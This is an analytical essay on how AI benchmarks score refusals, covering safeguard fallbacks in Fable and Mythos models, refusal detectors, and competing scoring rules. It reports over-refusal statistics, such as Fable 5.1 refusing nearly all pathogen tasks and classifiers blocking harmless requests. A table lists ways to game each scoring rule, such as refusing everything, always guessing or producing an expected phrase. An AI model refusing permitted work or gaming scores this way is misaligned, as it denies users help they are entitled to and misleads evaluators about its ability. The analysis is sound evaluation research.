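Task length probably also matters. If each request had a 2 per cent chance of triggering a classifier, a task of ten requests would have an 82 per cent chance of finishing without a fallback, and a task of 100 requests only 13 per cent. The tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without a fallback would therefore tend to be short, and short tasks are usually easier. Runs in which the model gives up early also send few requests and so are less likely to trigger a classifier, which has the opposite effect, but this effect is probably weaker.

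Biology tests also link refusals to task length. The software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times in total, and the model refused every long task. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens of output.

Those refusals also depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens and often refused to interpret human genetic data, even where the risk was less clear. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, because the remaining tasks were fewer and different in difficulty. It described examples of better reasoning instead, which seems the right choice because,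 with only seven tasks, a single answer changes the score by 14 points.

Vals AI could learn more about the 41.8 per cent by splitting Opus 5's own SRE Bench results into the same two groups of tasks. If Opus 5 also passed about 42 per cent of the 67 and 16 per cent of the 195, the 67 would be easier. If it passed about 16 per cent of both, Fable 5.1 would be much better than Opus 5 on the tasks it was free to complete. Neither result would show how many of the other 195 Fable 5.1 would have passed. From the counts alone, it could be any number from 0 to 195, and someone would have to run Mythos 5.1 to find out.

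The 10.69 per cent figure counts a task as a failure even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work and a fallback answered one request near the end. It is a correct measure of what Fable 5.1 completed without help, but much too low as an estimate of its ability.

The problem is smaller when blocks are rare, as on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the remaining 244, or 86.5 per cent, close to the blended score of 85.0. Those 244 tasks make up more than nine tenths of the test, compared with a quarter for the 67 tasks on SRE Bench.

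### How Fable 5.2 is scored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are still one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the public version as "Max, Default Fallback" and gives it 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score on the index. "Default Fallback" means the score is blended, as it was for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

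That label is better than a bare model name, but it doesn't show how much of the work another model did. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens. The earlier 8 per cent for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two figures are not evidence that the rate halved. A long task blocked near its start and one blocked near its end each count as one task, but the fallback model produces very different numbers of tokens in them. Anthropic's "less than 5 per cent" is a share of sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure.

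The three headline scores, 64.9 for Fable 5, 66 for Fable 5.1 and 65 for Fable 5.2, do not form a trend because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index between releases. By September it listed Fable 5 at 62.

Blended scoring now affects more than the Fable models. A later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models with classifiers that can decline a request, so a fallback may also refuse. If every model in the chain declines, the evaluator receives the last refusal. A blended score can therefore still include zeros caused by safeguards.

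### Anthropic's own tables

According to its system cards, Anthropic uses Mythos to show what the model can do and Fable to show what the public will experience. The cards specify which version each test used, but the choice varies from test to test, as does the treatment of blocked tasks.

In the main table of results for June, only four rows give a score for both versions.

| Test | Mythos 5 (%) | Fable 5 (%) |
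|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 |

These are tests of programming and computer use, and results on the first three suggest that the safeguards barely lower scores. The table gives only Mythos 5's score for Humanity's Last Exam and for BioMysteryBench, a biology test, and the card gives only Mythos 5's score for GPQA Diamond. Anthropic says it reports no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

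These choices all fit the stated principle, but together they mean that the card compares the two versions mostly where they hardly differ. A reader who saw Mythos 5's score of 94.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond would need Vals AI's results to learn that the public model refused about two in five questions when used through the API with default settings.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 in 20.9 per cent of the trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on the other trials, the ones Opus 4.8 finished must have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have. Yet Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5 overall. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or taking over another model's half-finished work may be harder than starting afresh. Some of the gap may also be chance, since each model had only 445 trials.

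The September tables include a more direct comparison. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened.

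The wording suggests that Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 with classifiers that it had since improved, so the public version might have scored a little higher at release. paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points, but the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the errors are independent. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 5.1 points or more about once in 14 tries. The footnote is good evidence that safeguards lowered the score, but it is much less certain that they lowered it by five points.

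Anthropic scored blocked tasks differently on two other tests, OSWorld and AutomationBench. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 "scored a zero" whenever the safeguards intervened, according to the September system card as quoted in paddo's blog post. paddo presents this as the same practice as on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where, by paddo's account, Opus 4.8 took over. But the two rules describe different products, because a user with a fallback model still gets an answer that may be right, while a zero represents a user who gets nothing.

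The June card, by contrast, states that Fable 5's scores included fallback answers, and AutomationBench was among the tests it reported. Anthropic therefore appears to have changed the rule for that test between June and September. A comparison of Fable 5's two AutomationBench results would need to account for this change.

### Whether to score the model or the service

These evaluators disagree partly about what a benchmark is for. One position is that a score should describe the underlying model. Researchers who track how fast AI is advancing, or who assess how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed, need to know what the model can do without them. A blended score is of little use to these researchers because it credits one model with another's answers.

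A score for the model alone also stays accurate longer than a score for the whole service, which may be out of date within weeks even though the weights have not changed. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time without retraining anything, and results on APEX-SWE fell by almost 11 points after it did. According to paddo, Anthropic claims that the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests.

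The opposing position is that a score should describe what people can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without the classifiers would measure a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use. It says evaluators should report the performance a developer can count on as well as the model's peak performance. Similarly, paddo approves of Anthropic's decision to publish the lower figures for Fable 5.1 and calls the result "the score of the model you are allowed".

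Another argument against counting only unrestricted scores is practical. If only those scores counted, Anthropic would be the only source for its own most important results, because independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5 and could not check Anthropic's figures for it.

Both positions are reasonable, but neither settles how to score a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators as choosing between a "pure" test of Fable 5 and a "practical" one. On GPQA Diamond, however, both of Fable 5's scores measure a service. The 55.56 per cent, which counts refusals as failures, is for the API with no fallback turned on, so it is not a pure test of the model. The 93.18 per cent is for the API with a fallback, which is also close to what someone would get in the apps. Only Mythos 5's 94.1 per cent comes close to measuring the underlying model.

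LatchBio gave Fable 5.1 the same biology tasks through two different *harnesses*, the software that passes instructions and tool results to a model. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3 per cent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 per cent in Claude Code, though the weights were the same. A published refusal rate therefore applies to a particular harness as well as a particular model, and an evaluator who doesn't name the harness omits a factor that can roughly triple the result.

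For most software companies, the blended score is probably the best guide, because they rarely trigger the classifiers and can turn on a fallback when they do. But a laboratory working on drug candidates would learn more from the 7 tasks in 100 that Fable 5.1 answered on TxBench-PP than from the model's first place on the Intelligence Index. It would also want Opus 5's score on the other 93, because Opus 5 would likely handle such tasks.

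## How scoring code recognises a refusal, and what it gets wrong

Every metric that accounts for refusals depends on a program to identify them. When a safeguard blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the API marks the response as a refusal. Most other refusals arrive as ordinary text, and the scoring code has to recognise them. If the code misclassifies a reply, a model can lose points for a correct answer or gain points for refusing to answer.

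### Credit for refusing in LoCoMo

LoCoMo tests long-term memory in conversation. Its public version has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. The right response to the 446 "adversarial" questions is to decline, and the other 1,540 have answers.

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) uses LoCoMo to test a memory system, which stores facts from past conversations and passes the relevant ones to a language model. Its test software includes a scorer in the style of LoCoMo's official one. This scorer can credit a refusal when the exact text of the reference answer does not appear in the passages the memory system retrieved. This works for adversarial questions, but the passages for an answerable question may contain the answer in other words, and the scorer can then credit a refusal that should be marked wrong.

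Suppose a speaker called Maya says she spends Tuesday evenings "at the wheel, covered in clay". The question asks for her hobby, and the reference answer is "pottery". The memory system retrieves her remark, which doesn't contain that word.

LoCoMo scores a reply by its word-level F1 against the reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. For "She makes pottery", these shares are 1/3 and 1, so F1 is 0.5. The table assumes that the scorer gives a credited refusal a full point.

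| Reply | Plain F1 | Official-style scorer | Refusal-aware F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pottery" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "She makes pottery" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "No information available" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The refusal scores twice as much as a correct answer in a full sentence. Joshi therefore defines *refusal-aware F1*. If y is the reference answer and ŷ is the model's reply, it is

- F1(ŷ, y) if ŷ is not a refusal
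- 0 if ŷ is a refusal

As printed, the formula gives every refusal a zero, but Joshi intends it only for answerable questions. It would also give a zero on the adversarial questions, where refusing is the right response.

The official-style rule also rewards bad retrieval. If the memory system fetches the wrong passages, they usually won't contain the reference answer, so the model gets credit for declining to answer. A system that retrieved nothing and refused everything could in principle get full marks.

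Joshi doesn't measure how much the rule raises scores in practice. If a model refused 77 of the 1,540 answerable questions and got full credit each time, its average would rise by five points. The main LoCoMo results for Eywa are unaffected, because they come from a judging model instead of F1. Joshi also describes only one implementation, so LoCoMo's own code may not have the same fault.

### GPT-4V's zero on celebrities

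Older image tests, by contrast, gave refusals no credit. *MME* (2023) asks two yes-or-no questions about each image. For each subject, it adds the percentage of questions a model answers correctly to the percentage of images for which it answers both questions correctly. The maximum score is 200, and random guessing would average 75.

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, scored zero on MME's celebrity questions because it refused to answer questions about individuals. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score so far below chance. On the artwork questions, it ranked among the top three models even though it lost points by declining to answer some questions about private collections.

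Refusals also lowered GPT-4V's score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) reports that the model refused four of 20 sampled questions. With so small a sample, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. The researchers could not explain why the model refused some questions about sensitive traits but answered similar ones.

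Strict match produced these zeros without any refusal detector. The researchers needed to identify the refusals only to explain the low scores.

### Fixed words, phrase lists and judges

Pan and colleagues make refusals easy to find by telling the model to refuse with the word UNANSWERED. They also instruct their grading model to mark a reply as "not attempted" whenever its answer contains UNKNOWN, regardless of the rest of the reply. If the grading model ignored capitalisation, it could mark a correct answer as not attempted, such as Ivan Kramskoi's painting *Portrait of an Unknown Woman*.

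Nadeau and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it begins with a required sentence, so "I cannot translate this sentence, but it roughly means..." gets full credit. A model may also repeat the sentence only because it is in the prompt. On a set of mostly attempts to get around safeguards, refusing everything would score 0.92, and Google's Gemma scored 0.91. Nadeau and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma's safeguards had worked or the model had just followed the default instruction.

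Phrase matching searches replies for expressions that are common in refusals, and it requires no special instruction to the model. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I don't", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". People then review the replies, partly because a judging model might itself refuse to handle questions that sound harmful.

The accuracy of phrase matching depends on how models word their refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of requests to design toxic proteins, checked the method on 200 replies, of which 94 were refusals. Phrase matching missed 41 of the refusals and, judging by its overall accuracy, wrongly flagged about four other replies. It would therefore have given a refusal rate of about 29 per cent, when the true rate was 47 per cent.

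Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested it on replies to questions from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. WildGuard, a trained classifier, did better still. But that comparison covers only replies on which the human annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) says that trained classifiers learn from generic data and may miss the way a particular product refuses.

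A judging model can recognise refusals in any wording, but it needs a definition of what counts as one. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, the judge at first missed abstentions in which a model blocked the risky step and completed the safe ones, so the researchers rewrote its instructions. The final judge's labels differed from the human majority's on only four of 200 replies, all of which the judge had labelled as abstentions.

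Even an error rate this low can be a problem when refusals are rare. About 136 of the 200 replies were not abstentions, and the judge wrongly flagged roughly 3 per cent of those. If a model refused 20 of 1,000 questions, a judge with the same error rate would flag those 20 refusals and about 29 other replies, more than doubling the measured refusal rate.

Judges with the same accuracy can also give different refusal rates. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, compared three judges with human labels.

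| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of the judge's reported abstentions that were real, and recall is the share of real abstentions that it found. Recall divided by precision gives the number of abstentions the judge reports for each real one. On this sample, GPT-4o would have reported about 80 for every 100 real abstentions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 97. Llama's total was closer because it had nearly as many false positives as missed abstentions. These errors would be less balanced on a test where abstentions were much rarer or much more common.

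The AbstentionBench judge also receives a label for whether the model should have abstained. Its prompt includes a warning that the label may be wrong, but the label could still influence the judge's decisions in doubtful cases. If it did, models would appear to abstain more appropriately than they do.

Two more studies checked a judge on 100 replies each. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge decided whether a model had complied with a request, and the two human coders agreed on every reply. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged its own replies to unanswerable questions, and one person checked its judgments.

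| Study | Detector | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Phrase matching | 77.5 |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Trained judge | 90 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Phrase matching | 90.0 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Trained classifier | 96.3 |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Judging model | 84 |
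| *AbstentionBench* | Three judging models | 88 to 89 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | Judging model | 95 |
| *AgentAbstain* | Judging model | 98 |

Phrase matching came second in both studies that compared methods. Comparing rows from different studies is much less useful because the studies used different replies and defined a refusal differently.

### A hedge followed by an answer

An exam question asks which profession is not allowed to draw blood, and the right answer is D. A model replies, "I don't know for certain, but the answer is D."

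| Detection rule | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Search for the required word UNANSWERED | Answer |
| Search for phrases including "I don't" | Refusal |
| Judge using SimpleQA's instructions | Correct answer |
| Judge using AbstentionBench's instructions | Possibly an abstention |

The reply doesn't contain the required word, so the first rule scores it like any other answer, and the hedge has no effect. If the model had written "UNANSWERED, though I would guess D", the same rule would have discarded a correct guess. The phrase list discards the correct guess even with the original wording. SimpleQA's instructions tell the judge to ignore the hedge, whereas AbstentionBench's define an abstention partly by whether the reply expresses uncertainty.

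A better judging model would not resolve this, because the two sets of instructions require different judgments. The evaluator has to decide whether a hedged answer counts as an answer and state that in the judge's instructions.

Replies that hedge before giving a final answer cause many of the errors that people find when they check a detector. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the detector agreed with people on 84 of 100 replies. Thirteen of its 16 errors were answers wrongly marked as abstentions, mostly hedged replies of this kind. The judge in *Over-Searching* also mistook answers for abstentions more often than the reverse, but only by ten to six, which could easily be chance.

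The result also depends on the order of the steps. Code that extracts an answer first finds D and awards the point, but code that checks for refusals first may never reach the D. Under refusal-aware F1, a false refusal gives a correct answer a score of zero. Under a net score, it also removes the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that began every reply with "I don't know for certain" could avoid all penalties, though it would earn no points either.

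An evaluator can avoid forcing these replies into one category by recording separately whether each one declines and whether it contains an answer. The "mixed" flag that Suresh and colleagues use comes close to this. Counting mixed replies as answers would lower the refusal rate of their fine-tuned InternVL3-2B from 99.7 to about 69 per cent. Under the same instruction, the rate for a version trained with ORPO, a method that also learns from pairs of better and worse replies, would fall only from 99.1 to about 83 per cent. The two methods looked equal but would then be about 14 points apart.

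### What to save for re-scoring

Whether an evaluator can correct such a decision later depends on what the test software saved. These are the main items for each question.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | Matching results for the same question across runs |
| Full prompt | Checking what the model received and how it could decline |
| Full reply | Applying a new rule for answers or refusals |
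| Extracted answer | Finding parse failures by comparing it with the reply |
| Stop reason | Telling a blocked request from a reply that hit a length limit |
| Model that replied | Separating the tested model's answers from a fallback's |
| Scorer version | Telling a change in the model from a change in the scoring |

The stop reason is the easiest item to overlook, and the text of a reply cannot replace it. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on questions about videos, and 76 requests returned the error "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation" with an empty reply. The paper counted these as incorrect. Neither a phrase list nor a judge could have detected the policy violation from an empty reply.

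The researchers say that GPT-4o mistakenly classified the videos as policy violations. But Microsoft's Azure service uses the same error name when its content filter blocks a request, so a filter outside the model may have been responsible. Saving the error at least lets an evaluator count the 76 cases separately, since the empty replies alone could also have come from server faults.

For LoCoMo, an evaluator must also save the retrieved passages, because the official-style scorer checks them to determine whether a refusal earns credit. Joshi publishes these passages with each question, reference answer, reply and score, and records the settings of each run. Others can therefore apply a different rule to the same replies, although Joshi's list of saved items does not include a stop reason.

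Re-scoring has changed published refusal counts. When Xun and colleagues updated their extraction code for JMed48k, they found 67 more refusals, which raised the total for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini by 9 per cent. The models had not changed, but without a record of the scorer version, readers could have mistaken the rise for a change in the models' behaviour.

Rechecking can also confirm the code's original labels. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a review of 4,500 saved records that code had checked for words such as "cannot" and "undefined". A language model relabelled the records and a researcher reviewed the uncertain cases, which revealed only four false alarms. But the review had no separate label for refusals that the keywords missed, so it provides little evidence about that error, which was the most common one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*.

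### Replies to a different prompt

An evaluator can re-score a saved reply, but cannot tell from it how the model would have replied to a different instruction. Suresh and colleagues got extra refusals by adding an instruction to the prompt. They could not have found these by re-scoring replies to the plain questions.

Even the position of an instruction can change many individual replies. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it led InternVL3-2B to answer 113 questions it had refused and refuse 45 it had answered, though its overall refusal rate fell by only 7.6 percentage points. No one could have worked out from the first set of replies alone which 158 questions would change.

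The same limit applies to a forced guess. An evaluator can compute strict and conditional scores from the saved replies, given a way to identify refusals, but imputed scores require a second answer to every refused question. If the evaluator waits too long to ask for those answers, the company may have withdrawn the model or changed its safeguards, and any new answers may not reflect the model that originally refused.

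## What each scoring rule hides

An evaluator who has saved every reply still has to decide which figures to publish, because the same counts can support opposite rankings. In an invented test of 100 four-option questions, Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and refuses 30.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 60/100 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% | A |
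| Conditional scoring | 60/100 = 60% | 55/70 = 79% | B |
| Refusals credited at chance | (60 + 0.25 × 0)/100 = 60% | (55 + 0.25 × 30)/100 = 62.5% | B |
| F-score | 120/200 = 60% | 110/170 = 65% | B |
| Share of all questions wrong | 40/100 = 40% | 15/100 = 15% | B |
| Net score, penalty L | 60 − 40L | 55 − 15L | B if L > 0.2 |

The last row comes from solving 55 − 15L > 60 − 40L, which gives L > 1/5. A scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than a fifth of the credit for a correct answer.

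Strict scoring combines B's 15 errors and 30 refusals into 45 zeros. Conditional scoring hides that B left almost a third of the test unanswered. Of the 62.5 points in the third row, 7.5 are assumed, because no one asked B to guess. With a penalty of 1, B's net score is 40, the same as that of a model with 70 right and 30 wrong, or one with 40 right and 60 refusals.

Giving partial credit for refusals is equivalent to penalising errors. For example, giving refusals 25 per cent credit ranks models in the same order as deducting a third of a point per error. The equivalence fails if the evaluator measures a separate credit for each model, as imputed scoring does.

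On a question with n options, deducting 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer makes random guessing score zero on average, and this rule is common in human examinations. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied it to 31 models on three multiple-choice tests, with the option to abstain. The ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy, probably because the models rarely abstained on the two easier tests. If no model abstains, the penalty lowers the scores but cannot change their order.

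### If model B had answered everything

With no refusals, B's accuracy would be between 55 per cent, if all 30 missing answers were wrong, and 85 per cent, if all were right. These bounds assume only that B's other 70 answers would stay the same.

A's 60 per cent lies between them, so we cannot tell from the first set of replies which model would be more accurate if both answered everything. B needs at least 6 right answers out of 30 to overtake A, and blind guessing would get that many about four times in five.

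The gap between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, so they are not very informative for a cautious model. In GPT-5-mini's ordinary SimpleQA run, reported by Kalai and colleagues, the bounds were 16 and 79 per cent. When told to guess, the model got 22 per cent right. The lower bound was much closer, but no one could have known that from the first run's counts.

### Why refused questions differ from the rest

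Conditional scoring would give a fair estimate of full accuracy if the refused questions were a random sample. They usually aren't, because a model that abstains sensibly leaves out the questions it finds hard. The size of the distortion is

refusal rate × (accuracy on attempted questions − accuracy on refused questions)

If B would get a quarter of its refused questions right, this comes to 0.30 × (78.6 − 25), or about 16 points.

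Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct with an ordinary prompt and with one that invited it to say "I don't know". They used MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and two sets of open factual questions. The last three columns below are calculated from their results. The final column assumes that the invitation did not change the model's other answers.

| Test | Right, ordinary prompt (%) | Right, invited to refuse (%) | Refused (%) | Accuracy on attempted (%) | Implied accuracy on refused (%) |
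|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 | 65.3 | 20.3 | 81.9 | 75 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 | 53.9 | 25.3 | 72.2 | 51 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 44.6 | 30 |

Conditional scoring overstates the model's accuracy on all four tests, by 7.8 points on MMLU but only 1.3 on ARC-Challenge. The gap is small on ARC-Challenge because the model's refusals there were close to random. Strict scoring is further from the ordinary accuracy on every test, and on MMLU it is almost 17 points too low. But for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, strict scoring was closer, so neither rule is generally the better estimate of what a model would score without refusals.

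Dropping refused questions can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 20 biology questions and 80 others, and a model would get 90 per cent of the biology questions and 60 per cent of the others right. If a safeguard blocks all the biology questions, the model's conditional score is 60 per cent, although it would have got 66 per cent of the full test right without the safeguard. This can happen because policy refusals depend on the subject, and a model may be strong in the subjects its developer restricts.

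### How a developer could exploit each rule

Each rule has a strategy that raises the score without adding any knowledge.

| Rule | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Always guess | B would rise from 55 to about 62.5% |
| Conditional scoring | Answer only the surest question | 100% if that answer is right |
| Share of questions wrong | Refuse everything | 0%, the best possible score |
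| Net score | Refuse everything | 0, above any model with a negative score |
| Credit for refusing in a set format | Produce the expected phrase | Full credit on every question where refusing is correct |

Less extreme versions of these strategies are more likely in practice. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions a model gets wrong. It compares a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right with one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05 per cent of all questions, compared with 8 per cent for the second, but it also answers less than 5 per cent of the test correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the second.

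A model that refuses every question can beat real models under a net score, as it would have on AA-Omniscience in 2025. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On one of their two sets of factual questions, the combined system still scored below a model that never answers. This is a reason to include a "refuses everything" row in any table of net scores.

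The refusal format matters because a model can learn to produce a phrase without getting better at judging what it knows. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told each model how sure it should be before answering. When the threshold was 75 per cent, the models abstained on an average of 20 per cent of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91 per cent.

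With that line in the prompt, abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50 to 90 per cent, although the higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. Without the line, no fixed set of beliefs could explain a model's decisions on up to 40 per cent of questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. The experiment shows that wording can easily produce a high abstention rate, so a developer could get one without improving the model's judgement. Moon did not find developers gaming a benchmark.

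Printed answer options have a similar effect. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) made some reading questions unanswerable by removing their answers. Adding a "none" option led all 11 models to give fewer false answers, but ten of them also abstained more often on questions that did have answers. Without that option, two Gemini models were 0.3 points apart in accuracy but 42 points apart in how often they answered the unanswerable questions.

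For models that carry out tasks, the simplest exploit is to do nothing. In *AgentAbstain*, 17.8 per cent of the runs in which a model should have held back ended with the model taking no critical action and giving no explanation. The main score counts these runs as failures because they give the user nothing to act on. When the researchers gave these runs full credit, Kimi K2.5 gained 24.1 points on a measure that requires a model to act on one version of a task and hold back on another, and the new ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.81 with the original. Half credit changed the ranking less, with a correlation of 0.96.

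### Error rate against share answered

The problem of comparing models that answer different numbers of questions is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule compares the loss from a rejection with the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, so the system should answer only if its most likely class has a probability above 0.8. A net score with a penalty of 4 per error gives the same threshold.

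Varying the rejection cost traces a curve of errors against rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the curve is steepest at the start because the system first rejects the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, so each further rejection removes fewer errors. Current studies usually plot *risk*, the error rate among answered questions, against *coverage*, the share of questions answered. Researchers use these *risk–coverage curves* for language models and, as in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), for models that work with images and text.

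To draw such a curve, an evaluator collects an answer and a confidence figure for every question, then withholds answers, starting with the least confident. Model B's results give only one point, a 21 per cent error rate at 70 per cent coverage. Model A's give a 40 per cent error rate at full coverage. To compare them at the same coverage, the evaluator could withhold A's 30 least confident answers. If 25 of those were wrong, A would be left with 55 right and 15 wrong, the same as B. A would be better at that coverage only if more than 25 were wrong, and the scores in the first table don't show whether that is the case.

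Comparing models at the same coverage also shows where an improvement comes from. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a method that trains a model on a net score with a penalty of 1, with a simpler system that answered the same share of questions. The simpler system left the original model unchanged and withheld answers when repeated replies to a question disagreed in meaning.

Across nine combinations of model and test, TruthRL's answers were wrong 26.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31.3 per cent for the simpler system. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly, not from choosing better when to abstain. In each system, about 84 per cent of the questions it declined to answer were ones that the original model had got wrong.

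Sometimes one system scores higher than another whatever the penalty for wrong answers, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On the other set of questions that Terven and colleagues used, their trained program had a coverage of 30.9 per cent and an error rate of 14.5 per cent, compared with 20.2 and 23.0 per cent for a filter based on the model's own confidence. That is about 26 right answers per hundred questions instead of 16, and slightly fewer wrong ones, so the trained program wins at every penalty. Neither model A nor model B does, because A has more right answers and B has fewer wrong ones.

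Many studies reduce the curve to the area under it, which brings back some of the problems of a single score. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this area for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If a model's most confident answer is wrong, the error rate starts at 100 per cent and is still 50 per cent after the second answer, even if all its other answers are right. On a test of 100 questions, an error in the most confident answer adds about 520 times as much to the area as an error in the least confident. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors by the total number of questions instead of the number answered so far, which reduces the ratio to 100.

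A curve also requires an answer and a confidence figure for every question. A model that refuses in its own words gives neither for the questions it refused, so its curve stops at the share of questions it answered unless the evaluator asks again. Retraining may not extend the curve much. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

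### The Distributional Correctness Score

A model can be unsure even when it picks the right option, and none of the counts so far would show it. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score based on the probability a model assigns to every option, including "I don't know". With equal weight on right and wrong answers, the *Distributional Correctness Score* (DCS) is

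DCS = (p − w) × (1 − k)

where p is the probability of the correct option, w the total for the wrong ones and k the probability of "I don't know". It runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one, and full abstention gives zero. Burns compares two models on a question where the answer is C.

| Option | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
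| A | 31 | 15 |
| B | 27 | 5 |
| C (correct) | 40 | 40 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 39 |
| DCS | −0.19 | 0.12 |

Both models give C the highest probability, so both get full marks for accuracy. The DCS scores them differently because Model 1 assigns most of the remaining probability to wrong answers, while Model 2 assigns most of it to "I don't know".

Burns tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average DCS. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68 per cent. The number of options partly explains the negative scores, which Burns takes as a sign of significant tendencies to hallucinate. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten. On the four benchmarks with two options, no model scored below −0.001. Comparing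 the DCS across benchmarks is therefore unreliable without correcting for chance.

The score also rewards a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of one option and 40 per cent sure of another. If it reports those figures, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports complete certainty in the first option, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities earn the best expected score. Burns says that the DCS is intentionally not a proper scoring rule, because its purpose is to reward trustworthy behaviour instead of calibration. That aim is coherent, but training a model to maximise the DCS would teach it to report either certainty or ignorance.

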